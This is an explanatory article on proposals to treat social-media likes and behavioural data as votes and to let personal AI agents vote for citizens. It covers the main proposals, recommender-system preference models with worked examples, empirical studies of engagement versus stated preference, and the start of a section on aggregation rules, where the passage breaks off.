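# Likes as Votes: Recommender Systems and Personal AI Agents in Democratic Decisions

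## Proposals to count likes as votes and let software vote for citizens

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will respond well to and chooses or ranks what that person sees. Recommender systems order the posts in a social media feed and the films on a streaming service's front page, and they choose the next song in a playlist. They learn from explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a like or a dislike. Implicit feedback is behaviour not meant as a rating, such as a click, a purchase or the time spent on a video before scrolling past it.

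Over about the past fifteen years, some philosophers, economists and engineers have asked whether such data could be used in public decisions. If a music service can guess which song a listener will enjoy, perhaps software could guess which bill a citizen would support and then cast the vote. Some of the proposals are modest and would do little more than continuously display the public mood, which politicians would have to heed. Others would replace parliament with a legislature of software agents, one for each citizen. No country makes its laws in any of these ways.

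### How a like differs from a vote

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI, told a Toronto conference in 2022 that "all recommender systems are voting systems, in some sense". *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks*, an account of the session by its host, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, explains that the simplest ranking systems add up positive and negative responses, much as an election official counts ballots. More complex ones use neural networks to learn a ranking function from users' behaviour. Stray was discussing who should govern recommender systems, a question he preferred to put to small panels of citizens, so he was not endorsing elections run through a feed.

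A public vote normally has five features that a like lacks. Voters know the question, and every ballot has the same weight. The ballot is secret, which makes it hard to buy votes or punish people for how they voted. The authorities publish the counting rule beforehand, and the result is binding.

Suppose a woman in Leeds presses "like" on a video in which a comedian makes fun of a proposed rent cap. She may oppose the cap, or she may just enjoy the comedian. She was responding to a video, so anyone who reads her like as a view on rents is making an inference she doesn't know about. Her like also has no fixed weight. Somebody who presses the button two hundred times a day supplies two hundred times as much data as somebody who presses it once, and the platform can discount or amplify either person's likes. The platform also stores the like against her account. Votes are counted under a published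 rule, but Stray described companies that try out thousands of changes a year, in a process resembling "a complicated negotiation between multiple teams who monitor different metrics". Her like may alter her own feed and other people's, but it doesn't oblige anybody to do anything about rents.

Many real votes also fall short of this standard. Members of parliament vote publicly, some referendums are only advisory, and the US Senate does not apportion its seats by population. In a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, an online body whose members vote on money and rules recorded on a blockchain), members usually get votes according to how many tokens they hold, so richer members have more. Someone who wants to treat feedback as votes therefore need not supply all five features, but should explain which are missing and why that is acceptable. The known question seems the hardest feature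 to give up, because people who do not know they are voting cannot think the question over, abstain or object to its wording.

### Counting, predicting and casting

Writers use "likes as votes" loosely for three different operations, and often switch between them without saying so. A city council, for example, might have to decide whether to close a street to cars.

The council could count feedback as votes by tallying the likes and dislikes on posts about the street, and perhaps clicks and searches too. Each item in the tally is something a real person did, but it is hard to tell what the person meant by it.

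The council could instead predict votes that nobody cast. This requires a preference model, which learns from a person's feedback or statements what that person would choose. The model estimates how each resident would vote, including residents who have never heard of the plan, but takes no action itself. The council can check the estimates by asking a sample of those residents and comparing the answers.

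The council could instead let software cast the votes. A preference agent is software that uses a preference model to act for one person. If the council accepts the agent's vote, it is no longer using the prediction as evidence of what the resident would choose, but counting it as the resident's choice. Accuracy alone cannot justify that change. For example, a husband who could always predict his wife's vote would still have no right to fill in her ballot.

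Each operation can exist without the others. A newspaper might publish predicted votes only as a kind of opinion poll, and an agent might vote on its owner's written instructions without having been trained on any likes. The proposals below differ in what they would use feedback to produce, but none would pick a winner simply by totaling likes.

### The argument from scarce attention

Nearly all of these proposals start from the same complaint, that citizens have far more views than they have time to express. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning and coined the name "augmented democracy", illustrated the problem with figures from the US Congress in his TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*. According to Amara's transcript, the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in the 114th Congress and the Senate more than 3,000, and together they approved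 more than 300 laws. A Congress lasts two years, so a citizen who voted on every bill would face close to ninety a week.

That figure overstates the burden, because most bills die in committee without a vote of the full chamber. A citizen who voted only on the measures that became law would have faced about three a week. But even three a week, on subjects from fisheries to bank capital, is more than most people with a job would read up on, so the argument still holds.

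Representative democracy deals with the problem by bundling issues together, so that voters choose a person or a party every few years and leave the details to the winner. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins compare this to a "lossy" channel, which in information theory is one that loses part of the message. They write that a ballot squeezes a citizen's many-sided views into a choice between two candidates, or four or five with luck. Ten yes-or-no issues allow 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations of opinion, and a vote between two parties can distinguish only two groups of them.

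Bundling can even reverse the majority's wishes, a result that political theorists call Ostrogorski's paradox. In the example below, five people each vote for the party they agree with on most issues.

| Voter | Housing | Schools | Transport | Party chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Ben | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| Chloe | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| Dev | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
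| Ella | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Result | Blue, 3–2 | Blue, 3–2 | Blue, 3–2 | Red, 3–2 |

Red wins the election and can claim a mandate, although a majority prefers Blue's policy on housing, on schools and on transport.

Attempts to let people vote directly on issues have drawn little participation. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to common questions about the idea, cites Decide Madrid, which let residents allocate public investment (30 million euros in the round it mentions). In a city of millions, only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. After more than a decade, Chile's Senador Virtual, which asks the public simple questions about bills in the senate, still collected only a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concludes that direct democracy is limited by "cognitive bandwidth", the number of things a person can attend to, rather than by communication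 technology. Hidalgo thinks liquid democracy, in which people pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again, has the same problem, because a few people at the end of the chain still have to make all the decisions.

Turnout may also be low because people see no results from taking part. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who sits in the upper house of Japan's Diet, drew roughly that lesson from a tour of Taiwan's online consultations. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that Anno argues citizens tire of making submissions unless visible political action follows. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the votes in Madrid did affect how money was spent. Limited attention and a lack of visible results probably both reduce turnout, and software that saves attention addresses only the first.

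The egalitarian argument for these proposals may be the better one. Less affluent people vote less, so a system that demands more voting gives more influence to people with time and attention to spare. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) that this barrier would shrink or disappear if everyone had an equally good agent. That condition would be hard to meet, but citizens don't have equal means to participate now either.

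One objection to these proposals is that they lose the benefits of deciding issues together. A party programme has to fit inside one budget, whereas separate votes on a hundred questions could easily yield lower taxes together with higher spending. A legislature can also trade, amend and vote again, but Schneier and Sanders themselves note that a ballot measure with slightly wrong wording may have to wait years for another try. Hidalgo's answer is to keep revising. If the predicted votes on a bill came out at 30 per cent for, 25 per cent against and 45 per cent abstaining, somebody would have to rewrite the bill and test it again until it gathered enough support. This is a sensible reply, but it leaves a great deal of power with whoever does the rewriting.

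### Azuma: online traces as a limit on politicians

The Japanese philosopher and cultural critic Hiroki Azuma made the earliest of these proposals in *General Will 2.0: Rousseau, Freud, and Google*, which appeared in English in 2014. The book starts from Rousseau's distinction between the "will of all", the sum of everybody's particular wishes, and the "general will", which he described as a sum of differences. Rousseau thought the general will would emerge most accurately if citizens did not confer. Teraoka (2017), in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility*, explains that Azuma interprets this mathematically. The will of all is a sum of scalars, which have only a size, while the general will is a sum of vectors, which also have a direction. On this reading, a general will requires no discussion. It requires a very large collection of data about what people want, which Azuma thinks Google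 has.

The input is the record of online behaviour that people leave and mostly forget, which Azuma treats as their unconscious desires. Citizens do nothing further to supply it. People still deliberate, but the database limits what the deliberators may do. Azuma's rough prototype is the video site Niconico, where viewers' comments build up a *kuuki*, or atmosphere, that participants in the discussion have to read and respect. The proposal assumes that governments fail because they do not know what people desire, rather than because they refuse to act on it.

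Teraoka defends the scheme on grounds of access. Debate, online or off, includes only people who want to join it, and lack of interest in politics may itself result from how fragmented and complicated public issues have become. The desires of people who never join in should still count for something in a democracy. This is probably the best argument for implicit feedback, since explicit feedback misses those same people. But behaviour alone doesn't show which policy to adopt. A million searches about unaffordable rent are consistent with a rent cap, a housing subsidy or a building programme. That vagueness is acceptable in Azuma's version, because politicians would still choose among the three and be accountable for the choice.

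### Hidalgo: a software senator for each citizen

Hidalgo dates the idea of augmented democracy to a meeting with friends and a newspaper editor in Santiago de Chile on 11 January 2018. In the talk that followed, he asks the audience to imagine a senate with as many members as the country has citizens. Each member is a preference agent (Hidalgo says "avatar" or "digital twin") that can read every bill and represents one person's views, including unusual combinations that no party offers.

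Hidalgo divides the data into active and passive, much like the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. Active data come from surveys, questionnaires and, most importantly, corrections, which users make by marking the agent's prediction of their vote as wrong. Passive data are generated for other reasons, such as records of which newspapers people read, what they buy and what they do on social media. The talk adds psychological tests. Users would supply all this voluntarily, know what it was for and be able to withdraw it. Hidalgo stresses the contrast with political advertising, which exploits data that people had shared with friends.

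The user then picks a training algorithm from an open marketplace, where anyone may submit one, and can switch at any time. The user also chooses how much to be involved in the agent's decisions. In the Amara transcript, Hidalgo says users who like how the agent works can leave it "on autopilot", more cautious users can have it ask before every decision, and anything in between is possible.

Hidalgo wants to build the prediction step now and treats the casting of votes as a distant possibility. Despite the talk's title, Hidalgo does not propose to replace elected government. The systems would start in universities, libraries and non-profit organisations, with no official force. Each person's predicted votes would stay private, while the totals would estimate how much support a bill would have had if the users had voted on it themselves. Hidalgo calls the larger idea a dial. If every agent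 copied the votes of its owner's member of Congress, the result would be today's system, and from there a society could turn the dial as far as it wished.

Hidalgo also acknowledged that the software did not exist. Language models have since made the idea testable, and researchers have tested it. An early Twitter poll by TED found 47 per cent in favour and 53 per cent against. TED's followers lean towards technology, and Hidalgo thought many of them took the question to be about software choosing politicians.

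### Narita: data in place of elections

The economist Yusuke Narita is much more critical of elections. In *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, Narita (2022) says that nothing will change in Japan even if young people vote, and calls for new rules for politics itself. One chapter covers "silver democracy", the common Japanese phrase for older voters' dominance of elections. Another has sections headed "Toward Democracy without Elections" and "Democracy is the Transformation of Data".

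In this scheme, citizens supply behavioural data without meaning to. *Narita-type digital democracy and Audrey-type digital democracy*, a note by nishio (2025), contrasts Narita's approach with that of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Tang's projects ask citizens to take part openly in shaping policy. Narita's approach would infer what the public wants from unconscious behaviour and automate the forming of a consensus. GPT-4.5 wrote the note's summary, so it is weak evidence for the details, though it fits the book's headings. In a comment below the summary, Nishio is more pessimistic, saying that a society that makes no effort will fall into the Narita type and that effort can only delay this.

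Azuma and Narita draw on similar data but differ on who decides. Azuma leaves the decision to people who deliberate under pressure from the database, while Narita leaves it to an algorithm. Without those people, the vagueness of behavioural data becomes a serious defect, because the algorithm has to get from "many people are anxious about rent" to "cap rents at this level" on a question that no citizen saw.

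Anno's party, Team Mirai, takes a different approach called "broad listening", in which an AI interviewer asks people what they think and software summarises their deliberate answers. Schneier and Sanders report that Anno declines to use the results as vote counts because the people who respond are not a representative sample.

### Lavi: one person, one bot

Liat Lavi of the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design would give AI agents more authority than Hidalgo would. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. Together, the agents would form a "democratic swarm" that processes and votes on each legislative proposal. Lavi presents this as a return to direct democracy, which large societies gave up because communication was burdensome and the law was complex.

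The agent's design and training would reflect its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions, political views, social attitudes and preferences about the allocation of resources. Lavi does not say how the agent would acquire these, and gives likes and clicks no particular role. Owners would decide how much freedom to give the agent and could step in on any matter they chose. Lavi compares the relationship to hiring a lawyer, who uses expertise the client lacks to serve the client's interests and preferences. The comparison does not settle what the agent should do when its owner's interests and preferences conflict.

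Lavi sets aside errors, bias and safety as problems that others must solve first. Of the problems that would remain, Lavi considers populism serious enough to want separate procedures for constitutional and ordinary law, but regards power as the most pressing. Only people who hold central power could set up the system, and it would take that power away from them. Lavi calls this almost paradoxical and responds with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the model will certainly never be used if nobody develops it but has some small chance if somebody does. The same reasoning would support almost any reform with a non-zero chance of success, including many less risky ones, so it gives a reason to do research but hardly a reason to prefer this model.

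### Schneier and Sanders: a proxy that asks when unsure

Schneier and Sanders describe three increasingly ambitious roles for a personal AI assistant. In the first, the assistant advises its owner on candidates, donations and ballot questions, as simple voting-advice websites already do. In the second, the owner authorises it to vote on ballot measures, which could then number in the hundreds and offer several options instead of yes or no. In the third, millions of AI proxies debate and vote in a vast legislature. Schneier and Sanders use the phrase "far more speculatively" for the second role and "even more radically" for the third.

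Their proxy learns from its owner's voting history and past conversations with it. Of all the proposals, this one has the clearest rule for when to consult the human. The proxy need not consult its owner where past behaviour plainly indicates a position, but otherwise it asks clarifying questions. It can also predict the owner's answer to a new question, real or invented, and then check the prediction with the owner. Each wrong prediction helps to correct the model and to show the owner how far to trust it. Owners could set how often they are consulted to suit their tolerance for mistakes. The rule fails when the model is confidently wrong about its owner, because the proxy then never asks. Occasional checks on its predictions protect against this, but only if the owner doesn't turn them off to save time.

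In AI Frontiers, the two authors concede that there are "an awful lot of 'ifs' and 'coulds'" about trust. They also raise a more basic objection than error, which is that people form political preferences by arguing and learning, so there may be no finished set of views for a proxy to find. They conclude cautiously that perhaps people will let AI help them deliberate and build consensus, "but nothing more".

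### Buterin: personal agents for DAOs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, focuses on the narrowest and probably most practical setting, DAOs, which ask their members to vote constantly. In January 2026 he complained that when people must make decisions every week, "for the first month you see excited participation", but then they become less willing to take part or even stay informed (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*). Many members respond by delegating their votes. Buterin objects that they then lose any continuing influence, while a small group of delegates gathers power (Traders Union, *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*).

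Buterin proposed the alternative a month later in a post on X. "We use personal LLMs to solve the attention problem", he wrote, according to *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026). A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots. Each member would run one that had learned from their past messages and stated values, so it would rely mostly on what the person chose to say, with no prominent role for likes and clicks. The agent would vote on routine matters and pass important or ambiguous ones back to its owner. Cryptographic tools would hide who voted and how. Buterin also proposes public agents that summarise debates and identify common ground, and markets in which agents bet on whether a proposal will pass, so that good suggestions earn money and spam loses it.

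Unlike Hidalgo's experiments, these votes would count from the first day, because DAOs already move money based on members' votes and some members already use agents. With an agent, a small holder would not have to hand voting power to a large one. But the agent would not change how many tokens either holds, so where voting power depends on tokens, the large holder's agent would still outvote the small holder's.

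## How likes and dislikes become a model of a person's preferences

Any proposal that goes beyond counting likes needs a preference model, because an agent has to vote on bills its owner has never seen. The standard way to build one from likes and dislikes comes from work on film recommendations in the 2000s. It starts with a table of people's ratings in which most entries are blank.

### From a table full of gaps to a prediction

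Suppose a town runs an app on which residents can like or dislike proposals. Four residents have used it so far:

| Resident | Bus lane | Cycle path | More parking | Rent cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | Like | Like | Dislike | |
| Grace | Like | | Dislike | Like |
| Hugo | Dislike | Dislike | Like | |
| Ines | Like | Like | | |

The app has never shown Ines the parking proposal. Farid and Grace agreed with her whenever they rated the same proposals as she did, and both disliked this one. Hugo disagrees with her and liked it. Ines would therefore probably dislike it too. This prediction requires no information about parking, and the only information it requires about Ines is her two clicks.

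Matrix factorisation makes such guesses for the whole table at once. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain that it beat older methods, which looked up similar people or items, in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. The method gives every person a vector, a short list of numbers, and every item a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the numbers until multiplying the person and item vectors together gives results close to the known entries in the table. The same multiplication then estimates the missing entries. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. One might separate drivers from cyclists, but Koren and colleagues warn that others may be "completely uninterpretable".

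*Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering* (2018) gives the usual formula for a predicted rating:

s = μ + β<sub>person</sub> + β<sub>item</sub> + **a** · **b**

The first three terms are biases. μ is a baseline for the whole table, β<sub>person</sub> is high for somebody who likes nearly everything, and β<sub>item</sub> is high for an item that nearly everybody likes. The last term takes the person's vector **a** and the item's vector **b**, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Where the data are likes and dislikes instead of star ratings, a logistic function turns the score s into a probability:

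chance of a like = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

Suppose Ines's vector is (1.0, −0.5), a proposal's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the biases add up to 0.1. The dot product of the vectors is (1.0 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5. Adding the biases gives a score of 0.6, or about a 65 per cent chance that she would like the proposal.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are, which engineers call the loss. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) uses a common one, which for each answer is:

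loss = −[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)] + λ × (sum of the squares of the numbers involved)

Here c is the predicted chance of a like, and y is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. If Ines likes the proposal, the first part of the loss is 0.44, and if she dislikes it, 1.04. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss, such as 4.6 when a 99 per cent prediction is wrong. The second part penalises large numbers, so that the model does not infer extreme preferences from two clicks.

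After each answer, the software moves the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, a dislike from Ines would move her vector to about (0.95, −0.54) and the proposal's vector to about (0.74, 0.63). The change to the proposal's vector slightly changes the predictions for every other resident.

Clicks are harder to learn from because a record of clicks contains no dislikes. For each item a person interacted with, the experiments in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* therefore pick some items the person did not interact with and use them as negative examples in training. This approximation is tolerable for films, but on a civic platform it could lead the software to treat a resident as an opponent of a proposal she had never seen.

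### Learning from pairs and from written profiles

The app could instead show Ines two proposals and ask which she prefers. The usual model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, and only the difference between the scores matters:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), where d is A's score minus B's

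If one proposal scores 0.6 for Ines and a rival scores 1.0, she would pick the rival about 60 per cent of the time. Scores of −3.0 and −2.6 would give the same figure. A model trained only on pairs can therefore rank proposals for her, but it can't show whether she would vote for any of them. Recommender systems apply the same idea to clicks. Bayesian Personalised Ranking, the method used in *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering* (2023), treats every item a person clicked as preferred to every item they didn't, so here too an unseen item can count as rejected.

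*Simple Surveys* (Sengupta, Srebro and Evans, 2019) found in an experiment with paid online workers that the form of the question affects what a model can learn. Participants judged how safe street scenes looked, how much they liked paintings or how funny they found animal clips, with 100 items of each kind. Depending on their group, they answered yes or no, used a five-point scale, used a slider or chose between pairs. Each group had 50 people or slightly fewer. The researchers used matrix factorisation to predict 20 comparisons that each person had made separately.

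Slider ratings predicted individuals' preferences best in all three subjects, and yes-or-no answers, which resemble a like button, predicted them worst. For ranking the whole group's preferences, yes-or-no answers did about as well as the slider, and pairwise choices did worst. The poor individual predictions are a problem for preference agents, which depend on them, but less so for a council that wants only an overall ranking. These results may not carry over to subjects like bank regulation, which is quite different from paintings and animal clips.

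A language model can predict a person's vote without the table. The operator writes a prompt containing a profile, such as "rents a flat, cycles to work, opposed the last tax rise", perhaps with a list of past choices, then adds the text of a new proposal and asks how this person would vote. The model's parameters stay the same for everybody, and only the prompt changes. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" gives a figure like Ines's 65 per cent. She could read and correct such a profile, which she could hardly do with (1.0, −0.5). But where the profile has nothing on a subject, the prediction relies on patterns in the model's training text, so the model may give a cyclist the opinions that cyclists usually express.

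Written feedback takes more effort than a click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. Some participants thought an AI assistant could give users more control, because users' wishes are too varied for fixed buttons. Others doubted that people who rarely use simple controls would write full sentences.

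### New people and new proposals

The formula has little data to use when a person or an item is new, which engineers call the cold-start problem. A new resident has given no answers, so the penalty in the loss keeps her vector near (0, 0). The product of the vectors is then close to zero, and the prediction depends almost entirely on the biases. In the example above, her predicted chance of liking the proposal would be about 52 per cent, the same as any other newcomer's. The same problem affects a new proposal, because no one has reacted to it yet and so there is no evidence of which residents it suits.

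Recommender systems usually guess the missing vector from other information, such as a person's age and district or the words of a proposal. *Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization* (2018) tested one such method. The method's predictions were better than recommendations that ignored the individual, but worse than predictions for people and items with past ratings. Predictions about new users were more reliable than predictions about new items.

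That last result matters a lot for voting because a bill is nearly always new when it comes up for decision, whereas a film stays in the catalogue for years and gathers ratings. The wording of earlier bills helps with prediction, but an amendment that changes a single number can reverse somebody's view while leaving the text almost identical. It would probably work better for a council to ask a few hundred residents about the bill first and predict everybody else's views from their answers, though this would in effect be an elaborate opinion poll.

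New citizens are the easier case, because the software can ask them a few questions. In the experiment by Sengupta and colleagues, eight slider ratings per person were enough to predict 68 per cent of comparisons between animal clips, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

### What the model has learned

Even a model that correctly predicted every button Ines would ever press would still only model button presses, which can be as ambiguous as the like on the comedian's video about rents. A like on a political post may express agreement, amusement, loyalty to the friend who posted it, or a habit of liking everything from that account. Someone may press dislike because they object to the wording, or because they can't stand the speaker even though they support the policy. Training can't separate these reasons. If jokes attract likes, giving funny posts higher scores reduces the loss.

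Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumb up or down, which shows how a system's purpose shapes its data. According to Sengupta and colleagues, the company wanted more ratings, and also wanted to flatten the distinction between "guilty pleasures" and "great films" so that ratings would better match what people kept watching. That is reasonable for a subscription service, but public decisions should preserve the difference between what people enjoy and what they think is good.

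People also press buttons to steer their feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) identifies six kinds of explicit feedback, nine of intentional implicit feedback and 13 of unintentional implicit feedback. The most common explicit kind was marking posts as "Not interested", which 21 participants did. One of them observed that marking many posts this way could bring up more niche content. A "Not interested" on a post about the rent cap could therefore come from a firm supporter of the cap who has already read ten similar posts.

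### When impulse and judgement differ

People's behaviour can be a misleading guide to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

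Their model treats a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, with probability p, goes straight on to the next. The considered self gets an average value v from each item, and after each one still wants more with probability q. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The considered self decides whether to open the app, but can leave only when the impulsive self doesn't go on to the next item.

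A visit then has two phases. The considered self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W. After that, impulse alone carries the user through another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases together gives:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

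| Probability of impulse, p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to put down, viewing triples while the benefit falls to zero. Beyond 0.8, the user expects a net loss from visiting and stops using the app. Better content can produce the same viewing figures. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.8, the user again views five items on average but gets a benefit of 10 instead of 1. Average session length therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

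Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users better off. A well-meaning council with no advertisers would therefore make the same mistake if it learned from behaviour alone. The mistake isn't inevitable, because maximising viewing comes close to maximising benefit when little of the content triggers impulses and all of it is of roughly equal value.

The equations model time spent, so applying them to likes requires a further inference. Quickly liking an insult is impulsive, much like reaching for the next crisp, but liking something after reading a planning document probably isn't. The model also defines a person's real preferences as those of their considered self. That is easy to accept for crisps but harder in politics, where an immediate sense of unfairness may deserve some weight.

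### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured this gap on real political posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in a journal in 2025). They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order, described the emotions in each tweet, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

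Twitter's ranking used predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet. Overall, participants rated the tweets it chose slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The chosen political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so on politics, people's behavior did not match what they said they wanted.

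A gap of 0.18 standard deviations is modest, and the audit can't show how much of it came from likes, because the ranking combined many kinds of engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Still, the finding counts against using engagement to measure political preference, since politics is where the ranking did worse than a simple list of recent posts.

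Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. The list contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards opponents, so people's considered preferences may still be partisan. The pool was small, and Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of it, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply, and this third list showed people no more of their own side than the other two did.

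### Whether a dislike has any effect

Many users have thought that a dislike button does nothing, which gives them little reason to press it. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a 2022 test on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each person one of YouTube's own buttons, which the new button pressed in the background. Mozilla then counted recommendations that resembled a video the person had rejected. "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent of them, "Not interested" 11 per cent, and "Don't recommend channel", the most effective option, 43 per cent.

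Later tests found stronger effects. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the US political right, and most then tried 40 times to remove the topic using a single method. "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, and disliking recommended videos removed 30 per cent. Neither significantly changed the suggestions beside a video that was playing. The effects were stronger than in Mozilla's study probably because a program presses one button consistently, while volunteers keep watching whatever they like.

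Liu and colleagues surveyed US adults and found that 94 per cent knew about the "Dislike" button, but 44 per cent had not known about "Not interested", which was more effective.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied the viewing history of one TikTok test account onto others and then made the copies behave differently. In one trial, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The researchers then ran 15 trials across cooking, fitness and sports betting in which some accounts stopped skipping or rejecting a topic and began to watch it again. The topic came back significantly in 11 trials after skipping and in five after "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but some people who start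 watching again will have changed their minds, and viewing data alone cannot identify them.

These tests measure how a button changes a feed, but even when the button works, a click may reflect a passing mood. Dislikes are also rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were used about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones, so a table built from these reactions would contain almost no votes against anything. The few dislikes that exist can still be informative. Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X that dismisses a post to predict dislikes. When it included these predictions in its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3 per cent.

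### Asking people directly

Defenders of feedback as votes have a good reply to much of this, which is that platforms can ask users a clearer question. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this with surveys about individual posts, asking questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Because a survey normally goes to a random sample, the heaviest users don't dominate it as they dominate likes. YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said.

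There is some evidence that using survey answers helps. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. *USM* (2024) describes a TikTok model that learned from survey answers. After its launch, user reports fell by 1.75 per cent, dislikes by 2.57 per cent and the rate at which survey respondents called content inappropriate by 2.06 per cent. Both results concern the quality of a feed, and a person can want to see a post without wanting the policy it describes.

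Predicting the answers is much harder than collecting them. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. That may be enough to improve averages over millions of posts, but an agent that predicted its owner's answers this poorly should not vote on the owner's behalf. Accuracy may well improve with better models, and a person's answers on policy may be steadier than their answers on posts.

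The other weakness is that results depend on how a question is worded. Workshop participants often got different results from "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Cunningham and colleagues add that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Whoever wrote the questions for a public platform could do something similar, so somebody else should probably approve them.

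A civic button would go further than a survey about posts. Under each proposal the app could ask "Should the council adopt this?" and offer yes, no and "I don't know enough". Residents would know what they were answering and could still like the comedian's video without taking a position on rents. The evidence for such a button is indirect. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists controls that people actually use, and feedback that doesn't come from behaviour, among the field's open problems. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of users use their ranking controls, though one had raised participation as much as tenfold by making them easier to find.

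Likes would still be useful on such a platform because people leave far more of them than deliberate answers. Milli and colleagues mention a method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with people's stated preferences and helps predict them. A council could do the same by asking a sample of residents the civic question, checking which likes and clicks predict their answers, and discarding the rest.

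## How many people's ratings are turned into one decision

A council that knows what every resident thinks about a street still has to turn thousands of opinions into one plan. The procedure it uses is called an aggregation rule. In elections, the rule is written into law. Software trained on pooled feedback also has one, whether or not its designers thought about it.

Suppose 2,000 residents see a proposal for a bus lane and 900 like it, while 400 see a proposal for a cycle path and 300 like it. An app that ranks by total likes puts the bus lane first. An app that ranks by the share of viewers who liked each proposal puts the cycle path first, by 75 per cent to 45 per cent. Both rankings are correct calculations from the same data, so an engineer who picks one formula, perhaps because it takes less code, is choosing a voting rule.

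### The voting rule inside a shared preference model

The rule is harder to see when a developer trains one preference model on everybody's ratings instead of one for each person. Chatbot developers commonly do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two answers, and developers fit a single Bradley-Terry model to all the choices to give each answer a score. They then train the chatbot further to favour high-scoring answers.

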